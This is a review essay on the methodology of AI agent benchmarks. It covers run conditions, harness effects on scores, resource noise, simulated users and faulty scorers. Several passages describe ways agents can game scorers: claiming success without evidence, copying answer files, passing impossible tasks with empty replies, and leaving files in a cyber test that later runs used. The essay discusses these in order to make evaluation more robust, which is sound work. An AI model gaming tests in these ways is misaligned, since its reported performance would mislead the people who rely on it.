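| How results were combined and compared | Inside E | No separate part | Analysis plan |

Xuan and colleagues ask builders to specify starting states, permitted actions, the behaviour of counterparts, stopping rules and resets, but they do so in a list of principles separate from the formula. A builder who took only the formula from their paper would miss these requests.

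None of the schemes lists the claim as a component, although all of these researchers discuss it. In E: X → Y, the output is a judgment such as "fail", not a claim. "The agent failed 40 per cent of these tasks" and "this agent isn't ready to handle refunds" can be based on the same judgments, but the second claim needs much more support. A usable programme should therefore start with the claim and then answer every question in the table.

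### A map of existing benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues use their formula to sort existing benchmarks on two axes. One is what the agent interacts with: tools and environments (websites, operating systems, phone apps), users, other agents, or "hybrid and dynamic systems", which combine several of these with memory or a changing world.

The other axis is what the evaluation judges. For an agent that changes flight bookings, task success is whether it made the right change. Process quality and efficiency include how clearly it wrote to the customer and how many tool calls it made. Recoverability and robustness include whether it noticed and corrected a mistake, such as booking the wrong date. Safety, alignment and social competence include whether it revealed another passenger's details or pressured the customer into a choice. A benchmark can cover one or more cells of this grid.

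The map's main finding is that benchmarks concentrate on task success and few test recovery. Many record whole trajectories but use them only to decide whether the agent succeeded. Xuan and colleagues favoured works with academic impact, wide adoption or a place in the evaluation of leading models, and they don't present the map as complete. Popular benchmarks probably tend to have cheap automatic scorers, so the map may exaggerate the share of benchmarks that score only outcomes.

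Other surveys find a similar pattern with their own coding schemes. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work by typing commands, coded 11 benchmarks or small groups of benchmarks by the skills they reveal. Recovery from failure was an explicit target in only one of the 11. In five more, the tasks required recovery and the trajectory showed it, but the scorer gave no credit for it. Respect for permissions and limits on side effects was an explicit target in one, and nine gave little or no basis for judging it.

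Wang and colleagues compared 18 evaluation protocols, three for each of six kinds of product. All 18 judge the finished product, while five clearly judge the trajectory as well, five do so in a limited way and eight don't. The team chose the protocols for balance, so these counts aren't estimates for the whole field. The surveys also share a few famous benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, but three groups looked at rather different collections and all found that outcomes get the most attention, so the pattern is probably real.

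Cost is a simple case because evaluators can usually calculate it from records they already have. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to help review more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. They found that 20.7 per cent reported cost, 1.9 per cent reported fairness between groups and 77.6 per cent reported neither.

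Tool tests tend to measure success or efficiency, and multi-agent tests tend to cover safety and social behaviour. This is understandable, since tool calls are easy to count and honesty is an obvious concern in a negotiation. But an agent can also be dishonest when using tools or inefficient when negotiating. Bin and colleagues describe a similar split among command-line benchmarks, which mostly test safety separately from task success. An agent might do well on both kinds of test and still exceed its permissions when a long task becomes difficult, because neither test includes that situation.

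The map has the fewest benchmarks for hybrid and dynamic systems, and these mostly score success and process. Xuan and colleagues consider this the most worrying gap, because errors in a continuously running system can accumulate across sessions. That seems right, although part of the gap may come from how they define the categories. They list τ-bench under users, for example, even though it combines a simulated user, tools and a changing database. If every benchmark that mixes tools and users counted as hybrid, the category would have more benchmarks, but still few that last longer than one task.

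Researchers have added new benchmarks to this category since Xuan and colleagues made their map in May 2026. AGIBenchmark tests agents in persistent, changing environments and runs half of its base tasks in two different hidden worlds. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which has ten scenarios that each last several simulated days. Each agent runs every scenario three times with each of three personas, for a total of 90 runs.

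Proactivity-Gym also shows why such tests are hard to specify. Its scenarios contain 124 tasks, but a task counts towards the score only if its activation condition comes true during the run. This is reasonable, because an agent shouldn't be marked down for a problem that never arose. However, if an agent's actions help decide which branches of a scenario it reaches, two agents can be scored on different tasks, and an agent might score better by avoiding the difficult ones. Proactivity-Gym fixes the conditions in advance, which helps, but readers would also need to know which tasks each agent faced.

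### Academic papers and company reports

To compare academic papers with company reports, Xuan and colleagues sort the benchmarks in both into response-centred tests, task-driven extensions and interactive evaluations.

The researchers found the academic papers by following citations from well-known benchmarks to later papers with words such as "bench", "arena" or "gym" in the title, and by running yearly database searches. They kept a paper if it appeared at a top venue, had at least 1.5 citations a month or had at least 50 stars on GitHub. They compared the 360 papers from 2024 to 2026 with 43 families of benchmarks from the latest public model reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, after its labels had matched the researchers' own on more than 90 per cent of a hand-picked set.

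The companies have a larger share of task-driven and interactive tests, and a chi-squared test of the difference gives χ²(2) = 7.09 and p = 0.029. If both groups had the same underlying mix, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. If we treat the data as 403 separate items, Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, is √(7.09/403), or about 0.13, which is weak.

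The academic group consists of papers that introduce benchmarks, while the company group consists of benchmarks that developers chose to report, many of which came from academic papers. The study therefore doesn't show that the two communities build different kinds of benchmarks. Developers have an obvious reason to drop an old question-and-answer test once their models score near the top, and this alone could change the mix of benchmarks they report. Timing could also contribute, because the company reports are the most recent ones while the papers go back to 2024.

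The chi-squared test assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful here because companies often report the same benchmarks as their rivals so that customers can compare models. Xuan and colleagues counted each family once per source document. If a benchmark in all four reports was therefore counted four times, the real sample is smaller than it looks and the p-value is too low.

The classification is probably the weakest part. An abstract may well mention "multi-step interaction" but not whether the benchmark scores trajectories or only outcomes. The hand-picked set also consisted of prominent benchmarks, which may be easier to classify than obscure ones. If the classifier makes more mistakes on obscure academic papers than on the famous benchmarks in company reports, these errors could create or hide a difference between the groups.

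Rystrøm and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. They had a model read full papers and decide, among other things, whether a benchmark was "process-based", meaning that it tests connected tasks that together form a realistic process. That judgment is similar to scoring trajectories, though not the same. They measured agreement on a sample of 54 papers with Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 per cent is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 63 per cent between two human readers but only 29 per cent between humans and the model. The model classed 27 per cent of papers as process-based, compared with 9 per cent for the humans.

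Xuan and colleagues present their comparison as descriptive evidence that the move towards interactive tests is uneven, and it supports little more than that. It can't explain the unevenness or show how many benchmarks in either group score what happens during a run. Counting those benchmarks would require reading the methods sections, a fairly small job with 43 families in one group and a random sample of papers in the other.

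## Specifying the agent and the conditions of the run

The formula E: X → Y starts from a finished trajectory, but somebody first has to produce one. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, show how much has to be in place before an agent's first action. Their agent looks for the pairs of line failures that would do the most damage to an electricity grid, and they write each task as

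I = (G, x₀, S, T, A, B, E)

where G is the grid, x₀ its starting condition, S the set of failures to study, T the tools, A the permitted controls, B the budget and E the hidden scorer. This is a good description of the task, but it says nothing about the model, the scaffold, chance or what one run leaves behind for the next. A fuller list has fourteen entries:

| Condition | What to fix | What can go wrong otherwise |
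|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release, reasoning effort, output limit | Two teams test different models under one name |
| Scaffold | Prompts and control logic, with versions | A better prompt looks like a better model |
| Tools | Functions, error messages, treatment of malformed calls | An agent fails for want of a tool that its rival had |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between steps and between tasks | One agent works from notes while another starts afresh |
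| Starting state | Data, files, software versions, date | The flight in the task leaves before the run begins |
| Allowed actions | Permissions and limits | An agent earns credit by a route the builders meant to forbid |
| What the agent sees | Text or images, rules, hidden material | An agent finds the answer key |
| Counterparts | Model, prompt and brief of each simulated user | An easier customer raises every score |
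| Budget | Steps, tokens, money, time, memory | A patient agent and a thrifty one take different tests |
| Retries | Which failures earn another attempt | One team reruns crashes and another counts them as failures |
| Stopping rule | What ends a run and what happens to unsubmitted work | An agent that solved the task gets 0 |
| Randomness | Sampling settings, number of runs, how to combine them | A lucky run becomes the published score |
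| Persistence | Processes, accounts and files that can outlast a run | The result changes after the scorer has read it |
| Reset | What the harness restores and how it checks | One run's changes become the next run's starting state |

### Small changes to the agent

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that mostly involve waiting, such as watching a jobs page and applying when a certain kind of role appears. One version of the agent had a tool for sleeping a set length of time, and the other had a tool that waits for a condition and wakes the agent when the page changes. Both used GPT-5.4. With tasks stretched to 40 minutes, the sleeping agent completed 56 per cent and the waiting agent 69 per cent, and the sleeping agent cost about ten times as much ($4.65 against $0.48).

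A single instruction can also affect an agent's score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared two agents that differed only in a short instruction encouraging the model to stop and report when it got into difficulty. A script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and no advice on the task. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the instruction raised mean scores by 1.37 to 7.29 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. These gains came with higher token use, so they may partly reflect extra computation. On Terminal-Bench, some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly.

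Rodionov also had a script in the scaffold reset the game after a loss, instead of leaving the reset to the model. This recovered roughly 34 to 60 per cent of the gap between the general agent and one built specially for ARC-AGI-3, even though both agents could already read the rule for when to reset in the game's description.

More memory doesn't always help. In another of Rodionov's tests, agents went through seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered the scores of the GPT-5.5 agents. They helped GPT-5.6-sol at one effort setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one. Letting agents carry experience forward may therefore change which model scores highest.

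### Does the score belong to the model?

If a waiting tool or a line of instructions can change scores this much, a critic could reasonably complain that interactive benchmarks measure engineering rather than models. The largest published gap between setups is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to its provider. With the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

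ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has published a fuller comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with scores for six levels of reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Runs with the adapter cost less than standard runs at every level, for example $17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort.

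| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison, 62.7 against 99.9 per cent, takes the best score from each column, which mixes two effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the standard harness but less than 1 with the adapter, where there was hardly any room to improve. So neither reasoning effort nor the harness has a single effect size in these results.

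The dispute over which column to trust began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low official results to the loss of its earlier reasoning. The model had scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI argued that benchmarks never measure the model alone, and ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

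Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Let Y(m, s) be the expected score of model m in scaffold s, with every other condition fixed. A system claim compares whole agents, for example

Y(m₁, s₁) > Y(m₂, s₂)

where each provider may choose its own scaffold. A model claim needs

Y(m₁, s) > Y(m₂, s) for every s in a stated set of scaffolds.

To support the system claim, an evaluator should run each agent as its customers would use it, set the same limits on time and money for all agents, and record the version of every component. An airline buying a customer-service agent needs this kind of comparison, and doesn't need to know whether a difference in performance comes from the model or the scaffold.

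A claim about a model itself needs more runs than a claim about that model in one scaffold. Testing every model in a common scaffold shows only which does best there, and even a minimal scaffold can disadvantage a model that relies on its own retained reasoning. It is safer to test each model in several scaffolds and check whether the ranking holds. Rodionov describes such an experiment by Bandel and colleagues, with five models, five agent architectures and six benchmarks. In the closed-source comparison, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the architecture did, though the architecture still mattered for a given model. This suggests that scores contain a lot of information about models, but that one score from one scaffold isn't enough to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

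ARC Prize now labels and reports both setups, and Epoch AI, a research group, notes that each Terminal-Bench result is for a combination of a model and an agent tool. Reports of a score can still omit the setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent in a sentence that doesn't name the setup, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for relying on that number. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source harness, advertises a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, compared with an official 30.16 per cent. The higher figure comes from a vendor, and the difference can be attributed to the harness only if both runs used the same games and scoring.

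The comparison with people also depends on the conditions of the run. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and execute code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results from this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Machines, versions and time limits

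Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 results under six resource configurations, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest configuration killed the agent's container, the isolated environment it works in, as soon as the container exceeded the resources recommended for the task. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest configuration (p < 0.01).

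Up to three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent, but success rates did not change by more than the noise because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources also let agents use approaches that need a lot of memory. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while successes rose by almost 4. The memory limit therefore helps determine which model looks better. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they write any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

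The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Over ten runs of each of 227 problems, raising memory to five times the baseline added 1.54 points to the score. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know that the configurations match.

It also recommends publishing two resource limits per task: the amount guaranteed to the container and a higher amount at which the system kills it. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two limits differ only by noise. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. This makes the scores steadier, but they provide little evidence of how an agent copes when time is short.

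Evaluators have to decide which crashed tasks to rerun. If the harness reruns every task whose container died, an agent whose approach used too much memory gets an extra attempt. If it reruns none, a fault in the computing cluster counts against the agent. A sensible rule would be to rerun a task when the machine fails and count a failure when the agent exceeds a published limit.

The starting state can also change unintentionally, because tasks depend on outside software that its developers keep updating. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, list this drift among the defects that agent benchmarks accumulate. They found faults of various kinds in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. After repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order).

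Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to what a change requires. The first number goes up when agents have to run again, for example because of new tasks or different resources. The middle number goes up, as from 4.0 to 4.1, when the stored runs only need regrading. The last number goes up when existing results still stand.

### Stopping and chance

In the power-grid benchmark, an agent may check 80 of 1,035 pairs of failures and should then submit its list of the 20 worst. One model, Command-R, found on average 13.1 per cent of the true worst 20 but called the submit tool in only about one run in eight. Mylonas and colleagues used a strict rule that treats an agent that doesn't submit as having an empty list, so Command-R got credit for 1.9 per cent. Their benchmark also offers a mode in which the harness builds the list from the pairs the agent checked.

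The right rule depends on the claim. A grid engineer can't use an agent that never files its report, while a researcher interested in search ability would care about the 13.1 per cent. Mylonas and colleagues report both numbers. Their harness also repairs commands whose meaning is clear despite a formatting mistake, and they count the repairs. Command-R needed about 51 repairs per task, so a stricter interface could have lowered its results further.

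Waiting tasks have a different weakness. Maldaner and colleagues end a standard run after ten minutes plus a 30-second grace period, so an agent could pass many tasks by announcing at nine and a half minutes that the event had happened, whether or not it had seen it. To discourage this, the benchmark includes 20 tasks in which the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still working when the simulation ends.

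Results vary between runs even when every condition is fixed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. The success rate from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation still exceeded 1.5 points at temperature 0, which makes a model favour its most probable next word. Many published improvements are about as large as this variation.

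*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, reports three rounds of results for eight agents. Scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, but the same agents came first, second and last every time. Scores also depended on how the runs were combined. The benchmark's main results use the median run for each task, which gives the agent Hy3 a score of 9.76 per cent, lower than its score in any of the three rounds (11.16, 12.05 and 12.17). Readers therefore need to know how the runs were combined as well as how many there were.

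### When a run is over

In τ-bench, a tool finishes changing the database before the agent gets its reply, so the result has settled by the time the scorer reads it. An airline's real system might acknowledge a refund request now and process it an hour later. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, distinguish two conditions that such delays can break:

- **Outcome finality:** nothing that happens later can change the result that the score reports.
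- **Cross-unit separation:** one run can't change the relevant conditions or result of another run that the analysis counts separately.

Settling one run's result and protecting the next run from its changes are independent. If a run requests a refund, waiting for the refund settles that run's result, but the changed account may still be there when the next run starts. Giving the next run its own account protects it even while the refund is pending.

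Whether a result is final also depends on what the score is meant to measure. A snapshot of the database can show that no refund was visible when the conversation ended, but not that the refund failed. Likewise, a limit of 30 actions can be part of the task ("succeeds within 30 actions") or just the point at which the evaluator stopped observing the run. In the second case, work the agent has already started may still succeed.

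Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated the problem with a replay that involved no language model. A script repeated fixed tool calls to a local service, which applied each requested change after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. There were 50 trials at each delay, and the only difference between policies was how the evaluator dealt with pending changes:

| Scoring policy | Successes out of 200 |
|---|---|
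| Score at the endpoint, when the run stops | 50 |
| Wait for the change to finish, then score | 200 |
| Cancel pending changes, confirm the cancellation, then score | 50 |

Endpoint scoring and confirmed cancellation both produce 150 failures. After a confirmed cancellation, the failures are final because the changes can no longer happen, whereas under endpoint scoring the changes were still pending. In a control where every change finished before the tool replied, endpoint and final results agreed in all 600 trials.

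They then ran pairs in which run A requested a change and run B started a fresh task on the same service. A's change altered the value scored in B in 150 of 200 pairs. No carry-over occurred in 200 pairs when the service stored each run's values under separate names (namespacing), or in another 200 when the harness waited for A's change to finish, restored the original value and checked it before starting B. Analysts can instead treat each pair as one observation, which doesn't remove the carry-over but avoids counting 200 connected pairs as 400 separate results.

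Casheekar and Tangirala set the delays themselves, and 150 of 200 trials went wrong because three of the four delays were longer than zero. Other delays would have produced different counts, so the replay shows that the mechanism works but not how often it affects real benchmarks. They also cite a case outside the laboratory, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent left instructions and files during a cyber test and later runs found and used them. Metrics that assume independent runs, such as pass^k, lose their usual meaning when one run can affect another in this way.

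To see whether readers could detect such problems, they reviewed the public documentation of ten protocols, including WebArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench and τ-bench:

| What the documentation covers | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, or deliberate retention of state | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for counting runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

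RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, is one of the six that don't report how they handle unfinished work. Its agents can start long computations in the background, and its public sources don't cover what happens to any still running when time runs out. The ten protocols aren't a random sample, one person classified them all, and private code may contain safeguards that the documents omit. The review is therefore evidence of incomplete documentation, but it doesn't show how many benchmarks have wrong scores.

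The proposed remedy is an open-effects record, with an entry for every operation or resource that might matter after the run stops. For the airline's refund, an entry would contain:

- the run, the tool call that requested the refund, and the time
- the system that controls it and a transaction number for looking it up
- its status, such as pending, completed, cancelled or unknown
- what could still happen to it, and over what period
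- whether another run could encounter the changed account
- the latest check and its evidence
- how the analysis treats it, for example as closed, grouped with another run, or unresolved

The harness can fill in much of this record from the tool calls. Agents can report further effects, but an empty record doesn't prove there were none. If the refund is still pending, Casheekar and Tangirala would have the evaluator report the outcome as unresolved unless every possible later state would lead to the same grade. A few sentences would be enough for a closed simulator like τ-bench, while a test with open internet access needs a much longer account. Casheekar and Tangirala haven't tested whether evaluators who keep the record catch more errors, but the information is easy to collect for services that already issue transaction numbers.

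### Simulated users as part of the instrument

The simulated user determines when the agent gets the information it needs, so replacing the simulated user changes the test. Two studies from 2026 used real people to find out how much this matters on τ-bench.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people who played the customer across 165 tasks with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. This created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulated users also rated the agents' service more positively than people did.

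In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the shop tasks. Simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so an evaluator can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed number of points. Simulated users worked worst as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A company that relied on them could miss that its agent serves these customers badly.

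Rankings may depend less than scores on which model plays the user. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants that offer help without being asked, using three different models as the user. The Claude assistant had 49.5 per cent of its offers accepted when Claude also played the user, and about 80 per cent with either of the other models. The assistants ranked in the same order with all three, and there was no sign that simulated users favoured assistants running on the same model. But all three simulated users may be too cooperative in the same way, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of how real customers would rank the assistants.

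It is also hard to tell a good simulated user from a biased one. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately biased simulated users towards one agent and tested whether quality measures detected the bias. Measures of how faithfully the simulated users behaved as a group usually rated the biased version higher, with the unbiased version scoring higher in only 16 per cent of comparisons on average. A measure based on agreement between rankings did fall, but by only 0.04 on Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. The same behavioural measures detected a planted flaw in the users' profiles 93 per cent of the time. Realistic-looking conversations are therefore weak evidence that a simulated user treats all agents equally.

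*UserProxyBench* (2026) checks only whether the simulated user keeps to its assigned role, and scores this separately from the agent. This helps identify runs that failed because the simulated customer got the story wrong. But a simulated customer could follow its brief perfectly, state every detail clearly and still be nothing like the people who phone an airline. Builders need to check both adherence to the role and resemblance to real customers, and should publish the simulated user's model, prompt and permissions along with the agent's.

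### Realism against control

Xuan and colleagues suggest that academic benchmarks favour comparability and reproducibility, while people who deploy agents need evidence about long interactions and changing conditions. These aims often conflict in small decisions. In one SentinelBench task, the agent had to report messages about a payment system failure. Some background messages mentioned a broken checkout page, and it wasn't clear whether they counted. The builders replaced these messages because they considered such ambiguity outside the benchmark's scope. This gave the scorer a clear right answer, but a real inbox contains many ambiguous messages, and a good assistant might ask its user about them.

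Mylonas and colleagues made a similar choice when they used a simplified grid model that omits voltage limits. The model is fast and reproducible, but they warn that it can't replace a full security analysis. Realistic conditions are harder to keep constant. Anthropic's engineers noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because the language model's servers responded more slowly when busy. A live website can also change between one agent's run and the next.

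How much realism a builder needs depends mostly on whether the claim is about agents' rankings or their absolute performance. In the experiments with Terminal-Bench's repaired tasks, repeated rounds of Accelerate Bench and different simulated users, scores changed much more than rankings did. A well-controlled simulation is probably good enough for choosing between two agents whose scores are far apart, but it is poor evidence for a claim such as "this agent will satisfy 70 per cent of passengers". Rankings can change too, because a condition like retained reasoning or a memory cap can suit one agent much better than another.

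To make claims about an agent's absolute level of performance, builders need some runs with real customers, broken down by task difficulty and customer group, since Seshadri and colleagues found that the simulation's error varies with both. They can then use the simulation for repeated comparisons that would be too expensive with people. Within the simulation, it is better to vary a few conditions they suspect affect the results than to fix them all. For example, two simulated users and two memory limits make four combinations. With 50 tasks and five runs of each task per combination, that comes to 1,000 runs per agent, or about $2,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of a little under $2 a run.

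## Specifying and testing the scorer

A scorer can be a program, a model or a person, and it can give the wrong verdict even when builders fix every condition of a run. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) explains that these mistakes tend to stay hidden because most people treat the scorer's verdict as the definition of success, so they don't test the scorer.

A scorer for an airline agent could go wrong in four ways:

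- **It rejects valid work.** The agent books a flight that meets the customer's request, but the answer key lists only a different one.
- **It accepts invalid work.** The agent refunds the wrong booking, and the scorer checks only that a refund exists.
- **It corrupts the state it reads.** The scorer alters the booking database while grading, so the next program to read the database gets a false result.
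- **It credits a route that bypasses the intended skill.** The agent copies the right booking from an answer file that it was never meant to see.

The verdict on the copied answer's outcome is correct, so comparing the final bookings with an expert's opinion wouldn't reveal a problem.

### Valid work that fails

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and checked whether the agent had failed. The agents operated websites and desktop programs through the screen. The study found that 23 runs (15.3 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0) were not agent failures. The agent had completed the task in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other seven. Five more runs had too little evidence to decide.

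| Benchmark | What its scorer checks | Failures audited | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

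One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant met a search engine error and then a test designed to keep out bots. Evaluators should remove broken tasks like these from the benchmark for all agents, because they can't measure any agent's ability. If the scorer rejected valid work, however, evaluators should count the run as a success.

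The samples for individual benchmarks are small. WorkArena's clean result, for example, is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent. The labels are also uncertain. Two language models from different companies labelled every run. Two groups of people, working independently and without seeing the models' labels, then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. Across the four sets of labels for these 104 runs, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent, so the overall figure of 15.3 per cent is a rough estimate.

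In the audit, one model found 14 cases of rejected valid work with screenshots and 8 without them. The other found 10 with screenshots and 6 without. Publishing only text logs therefore makes a benchmark's scoring errors harder to find.

Dong and colleagues sampled only runs with a failing score, so they couldn't find any undeserved successes, and they leave that audit to others. Their finding therefore doesn't justify simply raising the published scores. Suppose an agent passes 50 tasks out of 100, and 10.7 per cent of its 50 failures are really successes. Its true score would be about 55 if it deserved all 50 passes, but about 50 if five of them were undeserved.

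### Invalid work that passes

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks for both false passes and false failures. In τ-bench's airline domain, 38 per cent of the tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket when the policy forbids it. The correct result for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returned only empty replies passed them all. It scored 38 per cent, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent.

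In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips. Its scorer ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of AI-written programs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. In WebArena, loose text matching and an unchecked model judge inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. The largest underestimate Zhu and colleagues found was in OSWorld, where website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's measured performance by 28 points.

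The empty-reply agent is an artificial test, like the altered scripts that Hua and colleagues ran on APEX-SWE. The KernelBench figure is better evidence of actual inflation because it comes from programs that a system produced while trying to do the task.

Scoring errors can make close rankings unreliable without clearly favouring any agent. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Correcting the errors reorders these neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes does, so the errors seem to act mostly as noise.

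### A scorer that overwrites the result

Chen found an error that did affect agents unequally. τ-bench's scorer computes the expected database by loading fresh data and applying the reference actions to it. In the version Chen audited, the fresh data replaces the agent's database, which the scorer never restores.

This doesn't affect the success score in τ-bench's own runner, because the scorer takes a fingerprint of the agent's database before replacing it, and the runner uses the first result. But Chen's harness scored each run separately, after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the scorer compared the reference solution with itself, which inflated the scores.

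The study covered 30 shop tasks, two languages for the simulated user, six simulated users and four agents, with three repetitions of each combination, making 4,320 runs. The stored results gave a success rate of 94.3 per cent. Correcting them turned 1,244 successes into failures and no failures into successes, which lowered the rate to 65.5 per cent.

Chen couldn't rerun the conversations under the same conditions because the model provider offered neither fixed random seeds nor permanent model versions, so a script replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the result with the reference. All 33,402 tool results matched the original records exactly. The fault couldn't have affected the 137 runs that had hit the step limit, and the replay reproduced the stored database verdicts for all of them. These matches are strong evidence that the replay recovered the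 agents' real results. The correction didn't change the scorer's text matching, so the 65.5 per cent figure may still include some undeserved passes.

| Agent | Stored success rate | Corrected success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

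In the corrected results, the top agent changed from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.7-Plus. The original lead was 0.3 points, well within the uncertainty, so the stored results had not established a winner. The corrected results put Qwen3.7-Plus ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8.8 points (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 15.6), but they don't separate Qwen3.7-Plus from Qwen3.8-Max. These results cover only 30 tasks and one model provider. Even so, they show that subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't have repaired the comparison, because it would have left the ranking unchanged.

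This scorer also adds the reference actions to the run's action log. Chen cites a public bug report that found these actions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's archive. In 58 of the records, the log contained the full reference sequence although the agent had called no tools. A researcher using these logs to study agents' behaviour could easily mistake the scorer's actions for the agent's.

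τ²-bench avoids the overwriting problem by replaying the agent's calls and the reference actions in separate new environments. But replay can fail too. If a tool's answer depends on the current time, the replayed conversation may differ from the original. Some tools also change the database and then report an error, and a replay may handle these incorrectly.

### Planting faults in the scorer

Software engineers often test a test suite by deliberately adding bugs to a program and seeing whether the tests notice. Chen applied this method to scorers, using eight checks. Five concern the state that the scorer reads:

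- Grading a run leaves the state unchanged.
- Grading it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
- The order in which the harness grades runs makes no difference.
- If the scorer crashes, it restores the state and reports the crash.
- After the session ends, the environment still holds the agent's result.

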